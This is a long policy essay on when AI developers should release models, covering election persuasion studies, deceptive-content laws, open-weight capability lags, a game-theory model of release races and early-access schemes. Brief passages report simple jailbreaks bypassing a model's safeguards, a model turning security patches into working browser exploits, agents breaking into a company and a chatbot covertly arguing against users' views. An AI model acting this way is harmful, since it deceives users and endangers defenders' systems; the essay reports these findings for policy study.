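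In September 2026 the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

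If the AI's effect on opinion fades at a constant rate and ten months passed for everyone, the effect would halve about every 3.6 months. A conversation one month before polling day would then still shift opinion by 10.7 points on the day, compared with 1.9 points for a conversation ten months before. The effect may fade faster at first, which would make the last few weeks matter even more. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment by another group, found that AI could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, long enough to cover the end of a campaign.

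This makes late conversations more valuable to a campaign, but it doesn't make a late release more harmful than an early one, because a model released ten months before an election is still available in the final month. If people talked to it at a steady rate, the persuasion left on polling day would be about five times as great as with a release one month before. Considering persuasion alone, the safest time to release a model is after the vote, and the next safest is as late as possible before it. An early release can be safer only if people use the extra months to prepare.

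The calculation also leaves out other persuasive models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Anyone who wanted a persuasive chatbot for the midterms already had several to choose from, so an October release would have added only the difference in persuasiveness between the new model and the best existing one.

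### From an experiment to an election

People in these experiments agreed to have the conversation, usually for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did too but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

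Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely opinions vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation had about eleven times the effect on that scale. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so they think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

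Eight weeks is also roughly the length of a US autumn campaign. This result suggests that if someone secretly altered a popular chatbot in early September, its users' opinions on one policy would move by about a point by polling day. That could matter in a very close referendum if most voters used the chatbot. It would matter less in an election for a candidate, where people weigh many issues and party loyalty.

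In the US, experiments about candidates have found smaller effects than the policy experiments. In one experiment before the 2024 presidential election, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost. Brewminate reports that this shift was among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and that Harris supporters moved just over two points toward Trump. In experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

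A four-point change in a rating doesn't mean that four people in a hundred changed their vote. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation. If a campaign persuaded one voter in twenty to have one, the average rating across all voters would move by 0.2 points. Voters' attention may also be hardest to get in the final weeks, because every other campaign is competing for it.

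CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described midterm campaigns using AI to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to persuade them. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence after the midterms that the large effects from experiments had appeared in real politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, since a 14-minute conversation is difficult to reproduce outside a paid study.

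None of these experiments directly tested whether persuasion works better closer to the vote. The larger effects in Canada and Poland don't answer this, because the countries, candidates and parties also differed. A direct test would randomly assign voters to have the same conversation eight weeks, four weeks or one week before an election, then ask them all on polling day how they voted. It would show whether the advantage of a more recent conversation outweighs the disadvantage of reaching people who have already decided.

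### Laws that apply only near a vote

Lawmakers have been more willing than developers to tie rules to the calendar. South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigning for the 90 days before polling day and allows labeled ones at other times. But a snap election can leave less time than a fixed window covers. When the country's Constitutional Court removed the president in April 2025, the constitution required a new vote within 60 days.

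Brazil's electoral calendar also limits when the rules can change. The electoral court has banned deepfakes in campaign material since 2024, and by law it must issue its rules for an election by 5 March of that year. Its rules for the October 2026 election therefore came before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. A developer that wanted the court to take a new model into account would have had to give notice before the March deadline, at least seven months before the vote.

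US states have restricted deceptive election content for very different periods. Texas bans certain deceptive political videos in the 30 days before an election, Minnesota's 2023 law used 90 days, and a 2024 California law covered 120 days before and, for some content, 60 days after. No obvious evidence supports any of these lengths. If changes in opinion fade as slowly as in Hackenburg's experiments, a persuasive fake could still have most of its effect after 30 days, while a false claim about voting hours does almost all its harm in the last few days before the election.

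Most state laws also neglect that second kind of harm. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counted 20 states with laws on AI election misinformation in 2024, 15 of them passed that year. Most required labels, and almost all protected candidates and campaigns but didn't address deceptive content about the voting process. California's law did, but a federal judge suspended most of it in October 2024, about two weeks after it took effect, because it probably violated the First Amendment. The judge struck the law down in August 2025.

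Other state laws could fail for the same reason. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) finds strong protection for false political speech in *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 Supreme Court decision that overturned a law against lying about military medals. Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn’t Deepfakes* argued that many of the 2024 rules came only weeks before the vote, probably too late to have a meaningful effect on deepfakes.

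These laws all restrict what people do with AI near an election, but none stops a developer from releasing a model the day before one. A company that postpones its own launch avoids most of the First Amendment problem, because the amendment limits governments, not private companies.

### Releasing early, just before or just after

The main objection to releasing a model late in a campaign is that officials have no time to learn what it can do. On this view, a spring release may be safer than an October one, even though it gives people more months to misuse the model. Simple arithmetic shows when this is true.

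Suppose false voting information does nearly all its harm in the last *S* weeks before polling day, and that officials who have had time to prepare can stop a share *r* of it. An early release then does (1 − *r*)*S* weeks' worth of unprevented harm. A release *L* weeks before the vote, with *L* no greater than *S* and no time to prepare, does *L* weeks' worth. The early release is safer if

(1 − *r*)*S* < *L*.

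If *S* is four weeks and prepared officials can stop half the harm, an early release does two weeks' worth of harm. That is better than releasing three weeks before the vote but worse than releasing one week before. If officials can stop only a tenth of the harm, an early release does 3.6 weeks' worth, and almost any later date is better. So the objection depends on how much harm officials can stop when they have time to prepare.

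Election officials may not be able to do much at present. Bode and Groome report that Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst who studies AI and election administration, described a sizable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. Many officials lack access to useful tools, and those with access don't necessarily have the skills or time to use them well. They resemble the volunteer maintainers in Project Glasswing, who needed people more than they needed another model.

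The same arithmetic supports waiting until just after the vote, when false polling times can no longer harm that election and officials have longer to prepare for the next one. The weeks after a US election still carry some risk, because officials are counting and certifying votes. Stockwell warns that realistic fakes of ballot stuffing could undermine confidence in a close result. A developer worried about this would wait for certification, and so would have released Fable 5.2 in December instead of six days after the midterms.

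Officials who never see a model during a campaign also lose a chance to learn from it, though this loss is probably small. If Anthropic released a new version of Fable every ten to twelve weeks, about nine more would come out before the November 2028 election, and experience with a 2026 model might not help officials much with the last of them. General lessons, such as how to get a correction to voters quickly, would stay useful longer, and officials can learn those from the models already available.

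Officials can start preparing before a model's public release. A developer could give the 50 states' election offices a private preview in the summer, ask them to test the model's answers about their own voting rules, and release it publicly once they had certified the election results. Fifty offices is manageable, about the same number as in Glasswing's first group. The thousands of local offices that run US elections would still depend on the states to pass on what they learned.

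## How long one developer's delay lasts when rivals keep releasing

If OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra until after the midterms, a campaign that wanted a chatbot of that quality in October could have used Claude Opus 5.5. Both had the top score, 169, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, scored 166. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind, when the gap was eight points. At that rate, three points is about six weeks, but the margins of error are wider than three points, so Google may not have been behind.

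As in Commey's model, a delay keeps a capability out of circulation only until the delay ends or a substitute appears. For essays, legal drafting and political persuasion, a substitute is usually available immediately, because any public model of similar quality will do. A substitute for hacking takes longer to appear. Safeguards on the main hosted models block many hacking requests, so an attacker often needs an open-weight model, whose safeguards a user can remove.

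All of this assumes the delay doesn't affect when rivals release, which may be wrong. Some developers train their models on the answers of a competitor's public model, so holding that model back could slow them down. A rival that sees a chance to take the lead might instead release sooner.

### Open-weight models are two to seven months behind

The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a test index from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, the paper counts the days between the first time a public closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

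By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the previous 29 days. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a delay, since it measures how long Fable 5.1 was public before anyone could download a model that matched it. Moonshot had already been offering that model through its own servers since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

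Measured the same way, other open-weight models arrived later, with lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, but that lag matters less here because people could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Epoch's averages for general ability are a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, followed by the four-month estimate in May 2026. The lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the shorter figures overstate how good a substitute open-weight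 models are.

The largest downloadable models need far more computing power than a student's laptop has, though other companies rent out access to them. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

### The lag in hacking ability

For software defenders, the relevant lag is how far rivals' models trail in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. On the long attacks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released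 about seven months earlier.

That puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Its simulations also have no active defenders. The substitutes were also cheaper. A full-length simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

AISI couldn't say whether open-weight models would soon match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched it when it came out in August. Mantell and Stewart give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Epoch puts the lag at six to seven months, but it counts back from October. Raschka would count back from GLM-5.3's release, which gives about four months.

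Anthropic judged that Project Glasswing's advantage had run out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) stated that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Mythos Preview is also still ahead in Epoch's scores.

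But an attacker can use a weaker model than the one being delayed, as long as it is good enough for the attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who visited a malicious page, even if they didn't click on anything. For this kind of attack, an adequate substitute for a delayed model was already available.

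If Glasswing's head start had lasted 168 days, the length that worked best in *The Oracle's Gambit*, GLM-5.3 would have come out a few weeks before it ended. During those weeks, many defenders would still have lacked access to Mythos Preview, while determined attackers would have had something close to it.

### Which institutions can adapt in that time

The table compares earlier adaptation times with lags of nine weeks (Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 30 weeks (the top of AISI's range for hacking).

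| Change | Time it took or would take | Within 9 weeks? | Within 30 weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge issues a standing order | Days | Yes | Yes |
| A company fixes a software flaw, industry average | 9 weeks | Just | Yes |
| An organisation patches an exploited flaw, as Moody's estimates | 13 weeks | No | Yes |
| One lecturer moves an exam into a supervised room | Up to a term, about 15 weeks | Sometimes | Yes |
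| A state court adopts a rule on checking citations | Less than 26 weeks | Unlikely | Yes |
| New York City's schools announce an AI policy lab | 44 weeks | No | No |
| Federal courts adopt a rule of evidence | At least 120 weeks | No | No |
| A university redesigns its assessments | More than 3 years | No | No |
| Volunteers clear Glasswing's November backlog | Almost 4 years | No | No |

The comparison overstates how much time schools and courts would gain from one developer's delay, because the lag that matters to them is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that lag may be zero.

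The outlook is better for software. A four-month lag is long enough for the average repair (nine weeks) or the average installation (13 weeks), but not always for one followed by the other, which takes an average of 22 weeks, about five weeks longer than the lag. As in Commey's examples, faster patching would help more than a longer delay.

These lags come from a period when leading developers released models every few weeks. They could be longer if one developer had a capability nobody else was close to. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores privately before release, so the lag behind their best internal models is probably greater. A developer could use that time before release to give defenders early access.

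### Qi's model of a release race

Competition may also shape the release date itself. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two developers that each choose when to release. A model's quality improves with development time *t*, quickly at first and then more slowly:

*q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−γ*t*).

Later income is worth less, at a discount rate *r*. The developer that releases first gets a share α of the market, and the other gets the rest. Time is measured in abstract periods, so the results show the direction and relative size of an effect but can't be converted into months.

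Take γ = 1 and *r* = 0.1. A developer with no competitors keeps working until another period of improvement is worth less than the income it would lose by waiting. That happens at

ln((γ + *r*)/*r*) = ln 11 ≈ 2.40,

when quality is about 0.91. Allowing for the wait, the whole market is then worth 0.715.

Suppose there are two developers and the first to release takes 60%. A developer that lets its rival go first can wait until 2.40 and receive 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. Going first with a rougher product yields the same amount at about 0.72, when quality is 0.51. Each developer would rather be second before that date and first after it. Past 0.72, each therefore tries to release just before the other, which drives both releases back to that date.

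The release date depends heavily on how much going first is worth. In Qi's own example, the first mover gets 70% and the date falls to 0.38. Adding a third developer to the 60% case, with the two followers splitting the other 40%, brings the date forward to about 0.28. Qi puts the best date for society at 2.64. A lone developer would release slightly earlier than that because it ignores harm to other people.

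### Whether compulsory waiting periods backfire

Qi claims that a compulsory wait makes things worse. Under such a rule, a developer must announce that its model is finished, then wait a fixed time before releasing it unchanged. Qi argues that a wait of 0.3 periods would lead developers to announce 0.3 periods sooner. They would still release at 0.72, but the model would be the one they had at 0.42, with a quality of about 0.34 instead of 0.51.

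That conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's equations. A wait that applies to everyone reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same percentage. The reduction cancels out, so developers still finish at 0.72 and release at 1.02, and quality stays at 0.51. Qi cancels it correctly in the appendix but still sets the announcement 0.3 periods earlier.

Qi accepts that the wait wouldn't backfire if developers could keep improving the model during it, and expects they would then release a better model later. The equations again give a different result. If quality and income depend only on the release date, developers can announce the model 0.3 periods ahead and still release it exactly when they would have without the wait.

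| Rule | Result | Announced | Released | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Both | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, model frozen | Qi's conclusion | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Wait of 0.3, model frozen | From the equations | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Wait of 0.3, work continues | Qi's conclusion | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| Wait of 0.3, work continues | From the equations | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

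The last row is good for institutions because they would get notice of every release without losing any quality. In the third row, they get a finished model to prepare for, if the developer lets them test it.

A wait could still backfire in the way Qi describes if something other than competition fixed the release date. Suppose a developer wants to sell to universities before term starts on 1 September. If it must first freeze the model for 60 days, it has to finish by early July and loses two months of improvement. Safety testing needs some kind of freeze, since a test of one version may not apply to the next, so products with a sales season do lose development time this way.

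Even with the algebra corrected, Qi's model can't be used to test whether time to adapt reduces harm, as supporters of a head start expect. It sets harm at (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the AI model's quality, so preparation makes no difference. A school that has had a year to prepare suffers exactly as much as one that first hears of the AI model on release day. The formula also implies that a better AI model is always safer. That fits invented legal citations, which better models seem to produce less often, but it doesn't fit Mythos Preview, which was dangerous because it was good at hacking.

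Testing that would require a term for the share of harm that institutions learn to prevent during the wait. Adding it might change Qi's ranking of policies, which puts minimum quality standards first and compulsory waits last.

### The dropped pause commitment and later delays

Qi predicts more broadly that competition makes it hard for one developer to hold back alone, and some events fit this prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment that, if its safety measures fell behind, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other developers carried on.

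Qi calls the change a direct confirmation of the model, which is too strong a claim for one event. Anthropic has since delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and paused new frontier releases without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which shows that a company can still decide to pause after giving up a promise to do so.

Kaplan's argument also applies more to some harms than others. If OpenAI offers a model that writes essays equally well, Anthropic doesn't help schools by waiting. But Anthropic was about four months ahead of open-weight models in hacking when it limited access to Mythos Preview, and defenders used that time to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox alone.

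Moonshot used another way to extend a lag with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. Because Moonshot made this change during development, it affected what the model could do on every later date. It's also one of the few precautions that stays with an open-weight model after people download it.

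Moonshot and Z.ai also staged their releases. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training remains when people run the model on their own machines, and they can often undo it.

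### Calls to slow down together

Since the summer, some developers have asked for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

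Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he outlined a law that might require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and might let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These proposals mainly concern development. The 60-to-90-day wait limits what a developer's own staff can do with a model, but the company could sell that model to the public on the first day. A university would then face the new model with no warning, although the model after it might arrive later. Qi's worry about frozen products doesn't apply either, because the company could still improve the model before release.

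The wait could, however, shrink the leaders' lead. If it slowed them by 75 days per generation and open-weight developers didn't slow down, a 64-day lead would disappear within one generation. That is an extreme case, since the leaders' staff could still do research with the older model, and open-weight developers might slow down too if they had fewer new models to learn from.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has so far led to deadlines for internal controls. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their controls are due a month later. These deadlines don't set release dates, but the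 auditors could become useful if companies later agreed to set them.

### What a joint release schedule would need

If the leading developers agreed to give affected institutions access to any much stronger model at least 60 days before its public release, they would first need shared tests to decide which models the agreement covers. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a higher score than GPT-6 Astra on the measure Willison quotes, so a threshold on that test could cover the Chinese model and miss OpenAI's. General scores would also be poor measures of particular harms. Software defenders would want a hacking test, and courts would want a test of generated recordings. The questions would have to stay private so that developers couldn't tune their models to them.

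The companies' compliance would also have to be visible, because in Qi's model a promise to wait has no effect unless others can see and punish a breach. Each developer has an incentive to break the agreement. In the 60% case, if both wait until 2.40, each earns 0.358, which is 50% more than the 0.238 each gets from racing. But a developer that breaks the agreement and releases just before the other earns 0.429, 20% more than it would by waiting.

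A release schedule is easier to verify because anyone can see when a model goes on sale, whereas checking whether staff have used a model for research requires people inside the company. The agreement would still have to define what counts as a release. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 13 days before the public launch, and access for a long list of paying partners could amount to a general release.

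Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to keep products off the market limits what customers can buy, and regulators are unlikely to accept safety as a complete excuse. A government could avoid this by setting the release dates itself or exempting a narrow kind of agreement. Critics would probably still suspect the largest companies of protecting themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Qi's finding that more competitors lead to earlier releases also gives large developers a convenient argument for having fewer competitors.

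Open weights may be the hardest part of making a delay last. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. Opening a model brings outside help and reputation, but it also helps rivals. If a trailing developer opens its model and gains five points of progress while the leader gains two, the gap between them shrinks by three. The trailing developer therefore has a reason to publish its weights even when everyone else keeps theirs closed, and an agreement among the leaders doesn't remove that reason.

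Governments haven't filled the gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that an earlier White House framework for reviewing closed models' hacking abilities didn't appear to cover open ones. Some people would object if it did. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that open models also strengthen defence. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

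If open-weight developers stayed out of a joint hold, its length would be limited by how closely they trail the closed developers. If the closed developers had held models at the level of Fable 5.1 for 60 days from 1 September, the hold would have ended on 31 October, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A 90-day hold would have lasted until 30 November. For its last 26 days, the strongest available model at that level would have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, which no developer could withdraw.

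## Should developers schedule releases around institutions?

By delaying a release, one developer can keep a hacking tool from most attackers for a few months at best. Delaying a model that can write student essays may not help schools at all, because a rival already sells one. People who accept this still disagree about whether developers should plan releases around elections, exams and software repairs.

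### Short delays for preparation

Toner argues for short delays by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, inspectors would have to watch more and more people, eventually including anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner thinks a permanent attempt to stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading would become just as intrusive and would still fail. A delay of a few months avoids this, provided that people use it to prepare. Governments can do much of that work without AI, for example by teaching power companies what attacks to expect, planning how the economy would recover from a large one, and stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic.

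The US government has adopted a version of this idea. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider including those 30 days in their release plans.

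A 30-day head start is less than half the average time a company takes to fix a software flaw. If defenders need about five months and attackers find a substitute in four, Commey's formula gives a 30-day head start a 17% chance of working and a 90-day head start a 34% chance.

The main objection is that people may not use the extra time. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported during Project Glasswing still had no known patch after seven months. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that efforts to keep models away from attackers may take money and political attention from patching and upgrading systems. The June order is meant to support both kinds of work. It also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing flaws, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*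 (2026), but this doesn't solve the problem of volunteer maintainers who have no time to test patches.

### Frequent small releases

OpenAI argues that society adapts to AI by using it, so developers should release early versions and keep improving them. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Sam Altman writes that this approach lets people "form intuitions" while society and the technology "co-evolve", and calls it one of the company's best decisions. OpenAI now regards its 2019 delay of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, counters that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the philosophy OpenAI now recommends.

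The best evidence for OpenAI's view is that institutions rarely act before they see a product. New York City's schools did much of their planning after ChatGPT came out. Suppose an exam board needs a year to respond after the first model that worries it, and a developer improves its model every two months. If the developer releases each improvement, the board starts in month 2 and finishes in month 14. If the developer saves them all for one release in month 12, the board finishes in month 24. The board spends a year unprepared either way, but with frequent releases it faces weaker models for most of that year.

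This advantage disappears if the early models give no warning. Schneier (2026) points out in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that Claude Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two. A company that had seen only the earlier model would have had little reason to hurry. The board's response also has to keep working as models improve, and supervised exams probably will.

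Using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited use inside the company exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. A small group of users found these problems, and OpenAI could withdraw their access, so the case seems a better argument for staged release than for giving a model to everyone.

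### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change most of the economy quickly, whatever developers release. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they point out that a company can put a product online in a day but people take much longer to change how they work. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign them first.

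Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and to be wary of restricting who can have powerful models. A restriction can fail all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, whereas better defences help wherever an attack comes from. Road safety offers some encouragement, since deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seatbelts, airbags and speed limits, according to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. But deaths had been rising with traffic until then, so the precedent also shows how much harm people can suffer while they adapt.

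Slow adoption by employers doesn't protect a school from a student who hands in an AI-written essay today. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers, similarly, don't have to wait for an organisation to change. If misuse spreads in days and defences take months, delaying a release can serve a purpose even when AI is changing the wider economy slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that restrictions can gain a few months at most, so preparation matters more.

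Kapoor and Narayanan are less opposed to scheduling than this may suggest. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal democratic processes. A company that delays or advances its own launch by two weeks acts before any demonstrated harm and makes innocent users wait, but it uses no government power. They rank voluntary testing before release fairly low on this scale and think it could give defenders useful time.

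### What other users lose

A delay costs each user the difference in value between the new model and the best one they can already get. Suppose an upgrade would be worth 50 cents a week to each of 100 million people. Holding it back costs them $50 million a week, so a six-week delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $300 million in harm.

The value of an upgrade could be much higher or lower. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* predicts double-digit economic growth, effective and affordable healthcare, and rapid scientific progress. These are a company's hopes for AI in general, and delaying one model by six weeks would postpone only a small part of them. The same essay reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. Most people therefore probably don't use all the abilities already available to them, and much of the loss from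 a delay would fall on heavy users.

A delay could hurt some of the institutions it was supposed to help, such as courts if newer models cite fewer made-up cases. If a rival sells an equally good model, the delay does less harm to users but also less good, and the developer mainly loses sales.

### Who chooses the first users

Someone has to decide who gets early access. Anthropic made that decision for Project Glasswing, saying "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Schneier thinks Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objects to a private company deciding which infrastructure to defend first. If the company overlooks a hospital's software, patients who had no say will suffer for the mistake. Schneier also doubts that about 50 organisations have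 enough specialised knowledge to check medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, and proposes funded access for academic researchers.

Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* complains that people who study AI's risks in the public interest were also left out. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* calls Glasswing a useful precedent but warns that it lets a few private actors decide who can prepare for a potentially state-level threat.

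Releasing a model to everyone at once is also a private decision, and it favours whoever can use the model fastest. The objection to early access is strongest when the first users gain a commercial advantage as well as protection. Google and Microsoft, both Glasswing launch partners, compete with many smaller companies that had to wait.

Saying the world isn't ready for a model can also be good marketing, because it tells customers the model is powerful. Schneier notes that OpenAI, "not to be outdone", soon announced a hacking model that it also considered too dangerous for general release. Neither company was necessarily exaggerating, and Mythos Preview did find real flaws. But outsiders can't easily tell a genuine hold from a sales pitch unless the developer says in advance what would end the hold.

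Governments, rather than developers, could decide when models are released. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that regulators should be able to pause a release when a model crosses a preset limit. California and New York require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither state lets officials stop a release. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would keep growing, and cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control.

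Elections make government control particularly awkward. A minister running for re-election would decide which AI tools voters and rival campaigns could use before the vote. An independent election commission would be a safer choice where one exists.

### A release calendar for 2027

A developer that tried to avoid every critical date would quickly run out of dates. The table covers ten large countries in 2027 and blocks every Monday-to-Sunday week that overlaps the four weeks before a national popular vote or the main school exams. Exam weeks are based on each country's usual timetable and could shift slightly. France's constitution allows the first round of the presidential election on either 11 or 18 April, so the table accounts for both dates.

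| Country | National popular vote due | Main exams | Weeks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 24 October | No national school-leaving exam | 4 |
| Brazil | None | ENEM, two Sundays in November | 2 |
| Britain | None | GCSEs and A-levels, early May to late June | 8 |
| France | April, with a run-off two weeks later | Baccalauréat written papers, mid-June | 8 |
| India | None | School board exams, mid-February to early April | 8 |
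| Japan | None | Common Test, 16–17 January | 1 |
| Kenya | 10 August | KCSE written papers, first three weeks of November | 8 |
| Mexico | 6 June | No national school-leaving exam | 4 |
| South Korea | None | University entrance exam, 18 November | 1 |
| United States | None | Advanced Placement exams, 3–14 May | 2 |

If the developer holds the whole model back everywhere, it cannot release in 32 of the 52 weeks beginning 4 January. The longest closure lasts 19 weeks, from 15 February to 27 June, because India's exams overlap with the French campaign and Britain's exams begin straight afterwards. A model that is ready on a random Monday would wait an average of 4.3 weeks. If each week of delay costs users $50 million, that would come to about $210 million per release.

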